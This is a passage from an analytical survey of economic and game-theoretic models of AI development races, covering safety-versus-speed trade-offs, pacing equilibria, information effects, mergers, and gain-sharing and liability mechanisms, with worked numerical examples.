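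When capability matters more, public information becomes the most dangerous. With two fully hostile teams and µ = 2, the risk is zero without information, 0.33 with private information and 0.42 with public information. Under private information, the winner takes great risks only if it is weak, which requires every team to be weak, whereas under public information it does so whenever the top two teams are close in capability, which is more likely.

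The public case also shows that it matters which teams merge. Suppose three fully hostile teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The leader's safety is 0.1, so it expects a payoff of 0.1 and the others expect nothing. If the top two merge into a team with a capability of 0.9, their lead grows to 0.4 and their AI succeeds with probability 0.4. An equal split then gives each partner 0.2, which is more than either expected before. Neither gains by leaving if that restores the old race. A partner would gain only if it took enough knowledge to open a lead of more than 0.2 over everyone, including its former partner. If the second and third teams merge instead, and their joint capability is still 0.8, the leader's margin and the danger stay the same.

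### How surely a small lead wins

In Armstrong and colleagues' model the highest score always wins, however narrow the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax this assumption for a race between two states. Writing k for a state's capability minus its safety, they give state i a chance of beating state j of

e^(mkᵢ) / (e^(mkᵢ) + e^(mkⱼ)).

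The constant e is about 2.72, and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. If m is 1, a state that is 0.1 ahead wins 52% of the time. If m is 10, it wins 73% of the time. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the one used by Armstrong and colleagues.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners does more to improve a state's chance of winning. Private information, where each state knows only its own capability, never makes the race safer than no information. Public information is worse than private information only when decisiveness is high. In a simulation with enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, the two are equally risky when m is about 6, where a lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time. Below that, public information is safer, because states that find they are far apart compete less hard, and states that find they are close have less to gain from a small cut in safety.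 Armstrong and colleagues' warning about knowledge of capabilities therefore applies mainly to the late stages of a race, or to technology whose remaining steps are well understood.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 the United States Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. The United States hurried to build its own, and by 1961 it had 40 while the Soviet Union had only 4. The Soviet Union might have prevented the build-up by revealing how few it had. In the case of satellites, public information sped up the American effort. When the Soviet satellite Sputnik went into orbit in October 1957, the United States learned that it was narrowly behind, gave its own delayed programme priority and launched a satellite four months later. South Africa kept its nuclear weapons programme secret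 and set off no race with its rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to explain the model, so they are weak evidence for it. The model also doesn't represent the size of the arsenals, which created much of the danger in the missile race.

They also let the loser's precautions affect the outcome, as would happen if both states ran dangerous tests before one of them won. This makes the race more dangerous. When enmity is total and states know nothing about capabilities, giving the loser an equal share in determining safety halves each state's precautions (unless they were already complete). Each state now shares the benefit of its caution with its rival but still bears the full loss of speed.

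### Whether fewer rivals are always safer

Armstrong and colleagues find that more teams usually mean more danger, with one exception. With private information and a large µ, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to come first in a larger field. At e = 0.5 and µ = 4, the risk is 0.047 with two teams and 0.040 with five. At µ = 3, more teams again mean more risk, with 0.083 for two teams and 0.167 for five.

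Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds a more general exception. In this model, a disaster strikes everyone if the least restrained technology passes a threshold nobody knows in advance. If it doesn't, the players compete for a prize, and those who restrained their technology less are more likely to win. A player more cautious than the least cautious one lowers its own chance of winning without reducing the danger. In equilibrium, all players therefore choose the same level of restraint, and the player who values winning most determines how strict it can be. This is a harsher version of the problem of two governments that disagree about the danger, because no number of cautious partners in an agreement can make up for one reckless member.

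Let a disaster cost each player 1 and let victory be worth π to the most reckless one. For N players, Polborn's condition for an equilibrium implies that the pressure to loosen restraint is proportional to

(N − 1)π / (N(N + π)).

With π at 0.5, the pressure is 0.10 for two players and about 0.07 for five. With more players, a small advantage is less likely to change who wins. The pressure is highest with two players whenever the benefit of winning is smaller than the harm from a disaster. If the benefit is five times the harm, however, the order reverses, and the pressure is 0.36 for two players and 0.40 for five.

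Polborn's model disagrees with Armstrong and colleagues' mainly because the two make different assumptions about who can cause a disaster. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's carelessness does harm only if the team wins, so a team with many rivals can almost ignore it. In Polborn's model, the most careless team can ruin everyone even if it comes last, so it has the same reason to fear its own carelessness however many rivals it has. If the first powerful AI settles the contest, the case for merging five teams into two is strong. If several companies will operate comparable systems side by side, that merger might make the remaining teams more reckless, and only a merger into a single project would clearly help, because a developer with no rivals takes less risk in Polborn's model too.

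Having more competitors is dangerous again in a later model that Polborn co-authored, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). Firms in the model divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays arrival. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and its arrival is more likely to end in catastrophe.

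### Racing for a prize of negative value

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, the risk makes the expected value negative, yet firms still race. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, reports their explanation that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win while others are racing.

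A small example shows how this can be rational. Suppose success is worth 1 to the firm that achieves it and 0 to its rivals, and a disaster is worth −2 to every firm. At a 40% risk of disaster, building AGI is worth 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. But if a rival would otherwise build it at the same risk, staying out is worth −0.8. The firm is 0.6 better off taking the rival's place, even though it would be better still if nobody built AGI. If all the others reliably stayed out, the firm would too, because doing nothing is worth 0. Its only motive for racing is therefore the fear that a rival will build AGI, as in an assurance game.

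This reasoning may explain why some heads of AI companies warn of disaster while investing billions in AI and asking for regulation. A rule that binds everyone relieves a firm of the pressure to match its rivals. Such requests are consistent with self-interest in the model, but this doesn't show that any particular executive is sincere.

The effect of limiting resources also depends on the critical size. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. In a market with few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety. Above the critical size, it makes AGI more dangerous. A cap on computing power might therefore reduce the danger in a crowded market and increase it in a concentrated one, though it would delay AGI in both. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting the remaining ones so that they can pursue both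 safety and capability.

Two other measures work by changing how rivals respond. If one firm can credibly commit to moving slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. A government project that put safety before speed could have a similar effect. Adding an ordinary competitor increases the danger in most versions of Armstrong and colleagues' model, but losing to a cautious public project is less alarming than losing to a careless firm, unless the losers regard any defeat as a catastrophe. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues claim only that these measures improve welfare in some environments. The commitment does little unless rivals can tell that the firm is keeping it.

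### Desperate laggards and half-safe technology

Under Armstrong and colleagues' formula Δ/e, a race between teams that know each other's capabilities is most dangerous when the teams are level. In the preliminary draft *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a gap can be more dangerous. Their model follows two states over many periods as each state's knowledge advances by chance through three levels. In every period a state can wait or deploy what it has, and at the second level it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. At the third level the technology is safe. A disaster reduces each state's payoff by 1, and losing reduces the loser's payoff by e, the enmity, which is always less than 1.

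A laggard's choice depends on its enmity, meaning how much it minds losing, and on how much it can do with its cruder technology. If enmity is moderate, or the cruder version is unlikely to work, the laggard waits, and catching up raises the risk. If enmity is high and the cruder version has a good chance of working, the laggard gambles on a system it barely understands. Catching up then lowers the risk, because the laggard can reach the same performance more safely. Stafford and colleagues obtain similar results with three or more states.

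An agreement that slows only the leader may therefore either calm a laggard or bring it close enough to the leader to gamble on cutting safety. According to the draft, when a capable laggard is about to gamble, outside countries could help it catch up or help the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues caution that reducing enmity may work better than either, and in their model lower enmity never raises the risk.

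Safety research has less certain effects. In one of their examples, with enmity at 0.3, both states hold back from deploying their most powerful technology if it carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster. Below about 17%, they deploy it at every stage. An improvement that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would make each use safer but the race as a whole more dangerous. Partners in an agreement therefore have reason to be careful about sharing partial safety advances, because a partly safe technology reduces a defector's fear of disaster and makes racing alone more tempting. Sharing becomes helpful again once the technology is safe enough that states would deploy it anyway.

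### What a single round leaves out

In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, each player chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to a rival's choice. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might reach the equilibrium by gradually cutting safety in response to one another. But teams that can respond to one another can also deter the first cut.

The thresholds below use the payoffs calculated above and assume that the teams repeat the race, see any breach after one round and follow the grim trigger. To keep complete safety, five fully hostile teams must place a weight of at least 0.50 on the future. Merging them into two teams lowers this threshold to 0.15, and halving their enmity without a merger lowers it to 0.06. Halving enmity therefore does more to make an agreement hold, though the merger does more to reduce the danger of an open race. These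 thresholds don't apply if the first team to breach the agreement gains a decisive and permanent advantage.

Stafford and colleagues' model runs over time, but they consider only strategies that depend on current levels of knowledge, so a state can't reward a rival for past restraint or punish a broken promise. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) presents a companion model that allows for a self-enforcing pact, in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. When technological dominance is very valuable, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the laggard and the leader falls within certain limits.

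In a single round, a team can use what it knows about its rivals' capabilities only to decide how much safety to give up. Over several rounds, as Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge, states can sometimes do better by basing their conduct on what they see others do. Openness that is dangerous in a single race may therefore help to sustain an agreement.

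## When rivals keep to a common pace without outside enforcement

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh use a model to study when two rival firms would hold AI to a safe pace without government intervention. Each firm can speed up or slow down at any moment and immediately sees what the other has developed, so it can respond to a breach.

### A race against a moving safety threshold

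Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (the fastest development possible). Its capability is the sum of its past speeds, so racing at speed 1 for one unit of time adds one unit of capability. A firm that pauses keeps its capability and can resume at any time, whereas stopping is final in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a companion model. The frontier is the higher of the two firms' capabilities.

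A safety threshold marks the capability that safety research and institutions can handle. It advances at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can strike at a hazard rate λ. This rate may jump when the frontier crosses the threshold, and it may grow as the frontier moves further above it. A lagging firm adds nothing to the hazard, because only the frontier matters. A pause doesn't remove the hazard at once, because existing systems stay dangerous until the threshold catches up with the frontier.

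Until a disaster, a firm with capability A and a rival at capability B earns profit at the rate

e^(αA − βB), with α > β > 0.

Each firm's progress raises its own profit at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β. Because α is larger than β, both firms profit when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r, and development costs nothing.

The examples below use the illustrative values α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, with time in arbitrary units. Each firm's profit then grows at rate 1 if both race and at rate 0.5 if both pace themselves along the safety threshold.

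### What racing and pacing are worth

The racing strategy is to develop at full speed in every situation. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, while a firm that is ahead may race for a while, then waits until its rival or the safety threshold catches up. Firms that are level race if they are below the threshold and advance at speed g once they reach it. If they are slightly above it, they pause until the threshold catches up.

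For two firms that start level on the threshold, pacing forever is worth

1 / (r − g(α − β)),

measured in units of their initial profit rate. In the example, this is 1/2.5, or 0.400. If the hazard above the threshold is constant, racing forever is worth

1 / (r − (α − β) + λ).

The hazard acts like extra discounting, because a firm collects future profits only if no disaster happens first. The value of joint racing falls from 0.435 at a hazard of 0.3 to 0.345 at 0.9 and 0.313 at 1.2.

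When the hazard rises as the frontier moves further from safety, no single value of λ describes the race. Fudenberg and Koh therefore define the effective hazard as the constant hazard that would make joint racing worth the same as under the rising one. Their main results depend on where the effective hazard falls relative to two cutoffs.

### Three levels of danger

If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), joint racing is an equilibrium but permanent pacing is not. Between that cutoff and (1 − g)α, the racing and pacing strategies are both equilibria. Above (1 − g)α, the pacing strategy remains an equilibrium but the racing strategy does not. In the example, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

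At the lower cutoff, the two firms do equally well racing together or pacing together. Racing adds (1 − g)(α − β) to the growth of their profits, and the hazard subtracts λ. A firm can secure at least the value of joint racing whatever its rival does. If it races from a level start, it sets the frontier itself, so it faces the same danger as in a joint race, and its profits are at least as high because its rival cannot go faster than full speed. No equilibrium can therefore give it less than joint racing would. When joint racing is worth more than pacing, as at a hazard of 0.3, permanent pacing cannot be an equilibrium.

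The upper cutoff comes from the case of a firm that is already ahead of a rival who will race regardless. By slowing to the safety threshold, the leader removes the danger for as long as it stays ahead. It gives up the growth from its own progress, (1 − g)α, but its rival's progress is the same either way. Slowing down is worthwhile when the hazard exceeds this loss.

The gap between the cutoffs is (1 − g)β, so it exists only because each firm's progress takes profit from the other. If the two firms served separate markets, β would be close to zero and the gap would almost vanish.

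These regions correspond to three of the four games introduced at the start. Suppose both firms started level, faced a constant hazard, and had to choose permanently between pacing and racing. A lone racer would get T = 1/(r − α + gβ + λ), and its pacing rival would get S = 1/(r − gα + β + λ). The table gives the results for the example.

| Hazard | T: races alone | R: both pace | P: both race | S: paces alone | Game if choices were final | Equilibrium strategies when firms can respond |
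|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.556 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.303 | Deadlock | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.417 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.256 | Prisoner's dilemma | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.370 | 0.400 | 0.313 | 0.238 | Assurance game | Pacing |

Greater danger removes temptation, the gain from racing when the rival holds back (T − R). Fear, the gain from racing when the rival also races (P − S), is still positive in every row because one racer is enough to create the full danger, as in Abraham and colleagues' model.

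For this reason, other strategies might still produce a long race just above the upper cutoff, despite the label "pacing only." The theorem excludes only the strategy of racing in every situation, because a firm with a lead would sometimes do better to slow down. To limit how long a race could last, Fudenberg and Koh calculate a payoff that a firm can guarantee itself by pausing. The rival then takes the lead and has its own reason to avoid a disaster, which protects the paused firm too. Once this guaranteed payoff exceeds the payoff from racing forever, a perpetual race can't be an equilibrium that remains credible after every possible history.

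The guarantee requires r > α and g above one half, and it is strong enough to rule out a perpetual race only at very high hazards. With g at 0.9 and the other values unchanged, the upper cutoff is 0.2, but the formula still doesn't rule out a perpetual race at a hazard of 10, though it does at 20.

### Why the threat of a race is enough

In the middle region, a firm would gain by racing if its rival kept pacing. At a hazard of 0.9, it would get 0.417 instead of 0.400. But the rival sees the breach immediately and races too, so the firm that broke the pace gets only the value of joint racing, 0.345.

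This is the grim trigger with very short rounds. As rounds shorten, the weight on the next round approaches 1, which is enough to sustain cooperation whenever R exceeds P. T stops mattering because the defector receives it for no time. Fudenberg and Koh find that a delay before rivals can see new capabilities restores some of the temptation to defect, but their baseline model has no such delay.

Permanent pacing is therefore possible exactly when it is worth at least as much as joint racing. If it were worth less, either firm could race and secure the higher value. Otherwise, the threat to race forever after any breach keeps both firms on the threshold. This result holds for a wide range of profit functions, as long as the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α. Above that limit, racing may no longer be the best response to a breach, so the threat may not be credible. If the hazard is constant and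 above the limit, the firms don't need the threat, because racing alone is worth less than pacing together.

A common pace can be permanent only if each firm prefers pacing to racing at every level of capability the two will later reach. Suppose both prefer pacing today, but one will be able to sell far more once its systems can replace whole teams of workers. If racing then becomes worth more to that firm than pacing, the pace cannot be permanent, even if the other firm always prefers pacing.

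A mutually profitable arrangement isn't necessarily safe, either. When r + λ is below α, and the hazard is constant and between the two cutoffs, Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium in which the firms alternate between racing and waiting, and both threaten to race permanently if either breaks the pattern. With α = 2 and β = 1, this can happen at a discount rate of 1.2 and a hazard of 0.6. Both firms earn more than they would by pacing, but they do it by exceeding the safety threshold. If the firms could negotiate which equilibrium to play, they might not choose the one the public would prefer.

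### Both firms may want to pace and still race

At a hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth about 16% more to each firm than racing, and the firms can sustain it without a contract or a regulator. Joint racing is also an equilibrium, because a firm that expects its rival to race regardless has no reason to slow down. Its rival may be racing because it expects the same.

Suppose a firm tries pacing for a tenth of a unit of time while its equally advanced rival races, and then gives up and races too. The danger is the same throughout, because the rival sets the frontier. The firm stays behind for good, since neither can exceed full speed, and it loses about 8% of its total value. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how likely the rival is to reciprocate. The firm's own intentions don't settle how likely that is, and knowing that both firms would prefer pacing isn't enough either, because both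 already prefer it in the racing equilibrium.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position in the usual way, as a prisoner's dilemma. In the model, that description fits the middle region if choices are final. When firms can respond to each other, the outcome depends on what each expects the others to do, and what the companies say about one another matters more. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, quotes an Anthropic essay in which the company expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. A firm in the middle region should want this kind of conditional slowdown. But all the companies could sincerely offer it and still keep racing if each waits for the others to slow down first.

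Public statements can give firms a reason to expect restraint, but they carry a legal risk. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued them in September 2026. The plaintiffs allege that Amodei's essay and other leaders' replies on the same day amounted to an illegal agreement to slow development, which would reduce the value of paid subscriptions. They don't object to each company slowing down on its own. Huamani notes that Amodei had foreseen this problem and written that it would help if the American government mediated such discussions or at least enabled them.

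In the pacing equilibrium, it is hard to distinguish slowing down individually from agreeing to slow down. Each firm chooses its speed in its own interest, but its choice makes sense only because of what it expects the other to do. A government that let firms discuss their pace could therefore change the outcome without enforcing anything, by helping them settle on the same expectation. In the low-risk region, allowing these discussions would achieve nothing, because both firms prefer to race.

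Anthropic has since slowed down on its own. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei announced on 30 November that the company would delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks but continue smaller internal research. He said the company needed stronger safeguards, and he called for binding law because he considered voluntary measures insufficient. Within hours, OpenAI's leaders replied by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become.

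The model allows more than one explanation for the delay. A leader above the upper cutoff would slow down even if it expected its rivals to race, while a firm in the middle region might slow down hoping they would follow. How rivals behave during the delay will be better evidence of a common pace than their statements. Other commitments could make development safer without requiring companies to slow down. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists milestones for signatories of the White House accord, covering internal controls, outside auditors and board reviews. A company can meet all of them while developing as fast as it can.

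### Faster safety progress, greater danger and patience

Faster progress in safety lets paced firms grow faster, so they give up less by waiting. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the value of pacing rises from 0.400 to 0.435, and the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.3 and 0.6. A constant hazard of 0.9 previously allowed both equilibria, but now only the pacing strategy survives. When the hazard grows with distance, faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous and therefore more attractive. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the growth effect is at least as strong as this opposing effect if the hazard rises no faster at greater distances than near the threshold.

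Even very fast safety progress doesn't always rule out a race. If the hazard rises in proportion to a firm's distance above the safety threshold, it is almost zero just above that threshold, and racing firms stay close to the threshold when safety advances at nearly full speed. For some rates of increase in the hazard, racing therefore remains an equilibrium however close g comes to 1.

A higher hazard favours pacing because it lowers the value of racing without affecting firms that stay on the threshold. Patience also favours pacing if the hazard rises during a race, because the early part is then fairly safe and the worst danger comes later, when losses carry little weight for an impatient firm. With a constant hazard, the discount rate cancels out of the comparison between racing and pacing, since racing changes the growth of profits and the risk of losing them by amounts that stay the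 same over time.

Suppose the hazard is 6.41 times the distance above safety. At the example's discount rate of 3, the effective hazard is 0.90, so both strategies are equilibria. A more patient firm, with a discount rate of 2, gives the later danger more weight, and its effective hazard is 1.12, above the upper cutoff. At a discount rate of 8, the effective hazard is 0.41, and permanent pacing is impossible. The physical danger is the same in all three cases, so pressure for quick returns can destroy a common pace even when everyone agrees about the risk.

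Pacing also depends on where the firms begin. If they are level but already above the threshold, they must wait for safety to catch up while existing systems continue to expose them to disaster. At a constant hazard of 0.9, firms following the pacing strategy wait only if safety will arrive within about 0.12 units of time, in which joint racing would raise their profits by about 13%. If the wait is longer, they race forever, even where pacing is an equilibrium. Raising the hazard to 1.2 extends the acceptable wait only to about 0.19.

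### How far the assumptions hold

The model has only two firms, but it can be extended simply to n firms by assuming that each additional rival's progress also lowers a firm's profit at rate β. The lower cutoff is then (1 − g)(α − (n − 1)β), and the upper cutoff is unchanged. With α at 2, β at 0.5 and g at 0.5, the lower cutoff falls from 0.75 for two firms to 0.5 for three. Joint racing is less attractive with more firms because competition cancels more of each firm's gain, so pacing can be an equilibrium at lower levels of danger. But in this example the range in which both equilibria exist doubles, and all the firms have to settle on the same equilibrium. If a firm is 95% confident in each of four rivals independently, it can be only 81% confident that all four will keep to the pace.

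Both firms also know the hazard and exactly where the safety threshold lies. Research on climate treaties suggests that uncertainty about the threshold is more damaging than uncertainty about the hazard. Barrett (2012), in *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*, finds that treaties can easily coordinate countries if they know the threshold that triggers a catastrophe and avoiding the catastrophe is worth much more than it costs. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be doesn't change this result, but uncertainty about the threshold typically makes coordination collapse. A country that knows the threshold can see that a small step across it would trigger the catastrophe, but if the threshold could be anywhere within a wide range, each small step adds only a little risk and seems worth taking.

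Barrett's result doesn't transfer directly, because his countries decide how much to cut emissions rather than whether to match a rival's speed. But it is relevant to Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which the threshold gives both firms an obvious place to stop, because AI developers have no agreed measure of how much capability is safe. A common pace set by guesswork may also leave some danger, which weakens deterrence here as it did in the single-round calculation. If pacing leaves a constant hazard of 0.5 while racing carries 0.9, pacing is worth 0.333, less than the 0.345 from racing, so the agreement fails.

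The speed of safety research will probably vary, and the firms may be able to influence it. In the example with a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing stops being an equilibrium if g falls below 0.1. Firms that began pacing while safety research was progressing well could therefore stop when it stalled, which is when they would most need to pace. Slowing capabilities research might also speed up safety research by freeing resources. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they use their computing power, let an independent auditor check the figures, and shift some of it from capabilities research to serving customers and safety research. In the paper's illustration, capabilities research falls from 64% of computing power to 19%, and other research rises from 4% to 11%.

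If more computing power speeds up safety work, such a shift raises g and makes pacing more profitable. But nearly tripling the computing power for safety might not triple its progress, since researchers and ideas may be scarcer than chips. The model also leaves out the revenue from serving more customers during the slowdown. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, which they think would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover.

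A more serious limitation is that, in the model, a small lead raises profit only slightly, and the firm behind can go on earning and developing at full speed. In a race to reach AGI first, like the one Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model, a winner able to shut out its rivals would escape punishment. A leading firm could also escape punishment if AI systems sped up their own development, because it could then exceed the speed limit that binds its rival.

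Experience so far is closer to the gradual version. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*, an opinion article, observes that the leading model changes regularly and that Chinese models have stayed only a few months behind American ones. It argues that permanent dominance is implausible unless a winner disables its competitors. This record is reasonable evidence about competition among today's products, but much weaker evidence about a system that could do most AI research by itself. A firm that expects such a system soon may treat the present race as its last round.

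Finally, the firms count only their own lost profits. With a constant hazard, they prefer joint racing whenever the extra growth exceeds the hazard. If racing made profits grow by 20 percentage points a year more than pacing, they would accept a hazard just below 0.2, or about an 18% chance of disaster every year. A company can rationally accept that risk because it can lose no more than its own value, but the risk is absurd for everyone else.

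Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they took some of society's losses into account. In the example, firms prefer to race at a hazard of 0.3. If a disaster also caused each firm an extra loss equal to two-thirds of its own value, each would act as if the hazard were 0.5, which is enough to make pacing an equilibrium. Racing would also remain an equilibrium unless the extra loss were more than twice the firm's value. Society's losses from a catastrophe could be many times the value of any company, so if firms took even a small share of them into account, because of legal liability or their leaders' own concerns, that could be enough to make pacing an equilibrium.

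## Sharing the gains of AI among the rivals

A developer has less to lose by holding back if it will receive part of the gains even when a rival finishes first. In Roussel and colleagues' terms, sharing lowers the winner's advantage, W, and so reduces both temptation and fear. How much the rivals would have to share depends on how much they value finishing first.

### The leader's premium

Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, considers developers competing to deploy AGI. The payoffs of the leader, who deploys first, and the follower come from Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Let V be the value of a successful AGI, s the chance that it is safe, f the follower's share of the value, D each developer's loss from a disaster, and I the leader's sunk cost. Then

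leader's payoff = (1 − f)sV − (1 − s)D − I,

follower's payoff = fsV − (1 − s)D.

Subtracting the second from the first gives the leader's premium, which is how much better it is to lead than to follow:

(1 − 2f)sV − I.

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − s)D, cancels out of the difference between the payoffs of leading and following, because both developers suffer it whichever one deploys. Each unit the leader gives the follower reduces that difference by two units, because it lowers the leader's payoff by one and raises the follower's by one.

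Suppose V is 100, s is 0.8, D is 500 and I is 10. Without sharing, the leader's payoff is 80 − 100 − 10 = −30 and the follower's is −100. The premium is 70, so a developer that expects its rival to deploy will try to deploy first, even though its own expected payoff is negative. If D doubles to 1,000, the payoffs fall to −130 and −200, but the premium is still 70. Giving the follower a 40% share cuts the premium to 6.

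Tan uses the term "suicide region" for values of V at which leading is better than following but deployment costs the leader more than it brings in. The region lies between

I / ((1 − 2f)s) and (I + (1 − s)D) / ((1 − f)s).

The table shows how these limits move in the example.

| Follower's share | Premium when V is 100 | Leading beats following if V exceeds | Deployment pays the leader if V exceeds |
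|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 12.5 | 137.5 |
| 20% | 38 | 20.8 | 171.9 |
| 40% | 6 | 62.5 | 229.2 |
| 47.6% | −6 | 262.5 | 262.5 |

The region closes when the follower's share reaches (1 − s)D / (I + 2(1 − s)D), which is 100/210, or 47.6%. Developers then deploy only if V exceeds 262.5, which is also the level above which deployment benefits the two of them combined. This share approaches one half as the expected disaster grows relative to the sunk cost.

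Tan concludes that greater danger (a larger D) makes the problem worse because it widens the suicide region. But a larger D raises only the region's upper limit, so developers deploy no earlier than before, though the deployment they would have made anyway becomes a worse mistake.

The premium compares leading with letting a rival lead, so it measures the fear of falling behind, not the temptation to race while the rival waits. If both developers in the example waited, each would get 0, so neither would want to deploy alone and get −30. This is an assurance game, in which the danger deters a developer that trusts its rival to wait. Tan contrasts this case with a race already under way, in which each developer assumes its rival will accelerate, and argues that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. That is a good argument about rivals who no longer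 expect each other to hold back, but it doesn't apply to rivals who can still persuade each other to wait.

### Liability, warning shots and distrust

Tan's other remedy is a liability that only the leader bears, so that it doesn't cancel out. Before deploying, the leader would put money in escrow or a catastrophe bond, and would forfeit it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. Tan calculates that the liability should be 2D, the combined loss of both developers, which in the example is 1,000, or ten times the value of the AGI. Tan concedes that nobody could post that much for a global catastrophe, but argues that smaller sums would still help.

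The figure of 2D assumes that the leader pays only if its AGI turns out to be unsafe. If the leader forfeited the deposit for any uncertified deployment, as Tan proposes, a deposit of 200 would have the same effect. Sharing the gains further reduces the deposit needed. When V is 100, a deposit of 70 removes the premium if the follower gets nothing, but a deposit of 6 is enough if the follower gets 40%.

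Tan doubts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI disaster, would make the rivals more cautious, as some people expect it to. It would mainly raise their estimates of D, which has no effect on the premium. A warning shot would help if it led governments to impose liability or sharing. It could also help rivals who can still coordinate, because a higher D makes mutual restraint more attractive than deploying alone.

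A warning shot could even speed up the race if each developer considers itself the most careful. Tan adds a "saviour premium" equal to D times the difference between a developer's own safety and its rival's. If a developer puts its own chance of safety at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7, its premium without sharing rises from 70 to 120. An equal split lowers the premium to 45, but a warning shot that doubled D would raise it to 95. Sharing money can't remove this motive, because the developer wants to lead in order to prevent a disaster. Tan finds the same reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Joint safety testing might reduce the premium more than a larger payment would, if it convinced the rivals that their systems were equally safe.

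### A matchmaker that taxes cooperation

Kapelko objects that liability and compulsory sharing need an authority with power over all the rivals, and no such authority exists internationally. The alternative is a voluntary "matchmaker" that pairs AI companies for deals to share computing power, data and research findings. Companies rarely make such deals by themselves, because it is costly to find a suitable partner, divide the intellectual property and check compliance. The matchmaker does this work for a fee.

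Deals make companies more capable, which brings deployment closer and leaves less time for safety research. Kapelko therefore sets the fee equal to the expected harm from this acceleration, a charge economists call a Pigouvian tax. The matchmaker spends the money on safety research, which raises s and lowers the value at which deployment becomes worthwhile, until the suicide region closes.

A deal doesn't change how the rivals would divide the prize. If it raises each company's V from 100 to 110, the premium without sharing rises from 70 to 78. So the deal initially increases the pressure to race, and only the research it pays for can offset that.

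Kapelko proves that the region closes in finite time, but the proof assumes that the follower gets some share. The region is closed when

(1 − s)D ≤ If / (1 − 2f).

If the follower gets no share of the prize (f = 0), any risk of disaster keeps it open. With I at 10 and D at 500, the risk must fall to 0.25% if the follower gets 10% of the prize, but only to 4% if the follower gets 40%. The matchmaker therefore also needs the rivals to share the prize.

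The formula for the premium implies that, without sharing, the advantage of deploying first grows from 70 to 90 as s rises from 0.8 to 1, because winning is worth more when AGI is safer. This contradicts Kapelko's suggestion that the advantage disappears once AGI is safe enough, although the expected harm from the race does disappear.

Kapelko also shows that no number of deals is enough if too much of the research improves capabilities as well as safety. Even without this problem, doubling the flow of deals shortens the time to closure by only about 30% when safety research starts from a low level. Kapelko sees the matchmaker as a network for participants that can make deals across political blocs without breaking export controls. This probably excludes the American and Chinese government programmes. Even within one bloc, government pressure or funding might lead companies to ignore the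 matchmaker.

### How far rivals push the frontier

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh let rivals respond to each other, and the danger of a disaster restrains them. Two firms advance their technology at the same speed, and each chooses when to stop. A firm that stops can't resume, but it keeps earning from the technology it has. The risk of disaster depends on the more advanced firm's technology and lasts only while that technology is still advancing. Each firm sees immediately when the other stops.

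A firm that goes a little further raises its future profits by some percentage but risks losing them all. Going further alone is worthwhile as long as the rate at which its profits grow exceeds the hazard. Fudenberg and Koh use this comparison to find two bounds that hold in every equilibrium:

- The upper bound is the point at which a firm level with its rival would no longer gain by going on alone. If one firm stops there, the other has no reason to continue. Each firm can therefore end the race by stopping, and neither goes further.
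- The lower bound is the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had never left the starting line. The last firm to stop faces a rival at least that advanced. The model assumes that a rival's progress never weakens a firm's own incentive to advance, so the last firm goes at least this far.

In their contest example, a firm with technology x and a rival at y earns profit in proportion to

e^(βx) × e^(γx) / (e^(γx) + e^(γy)).

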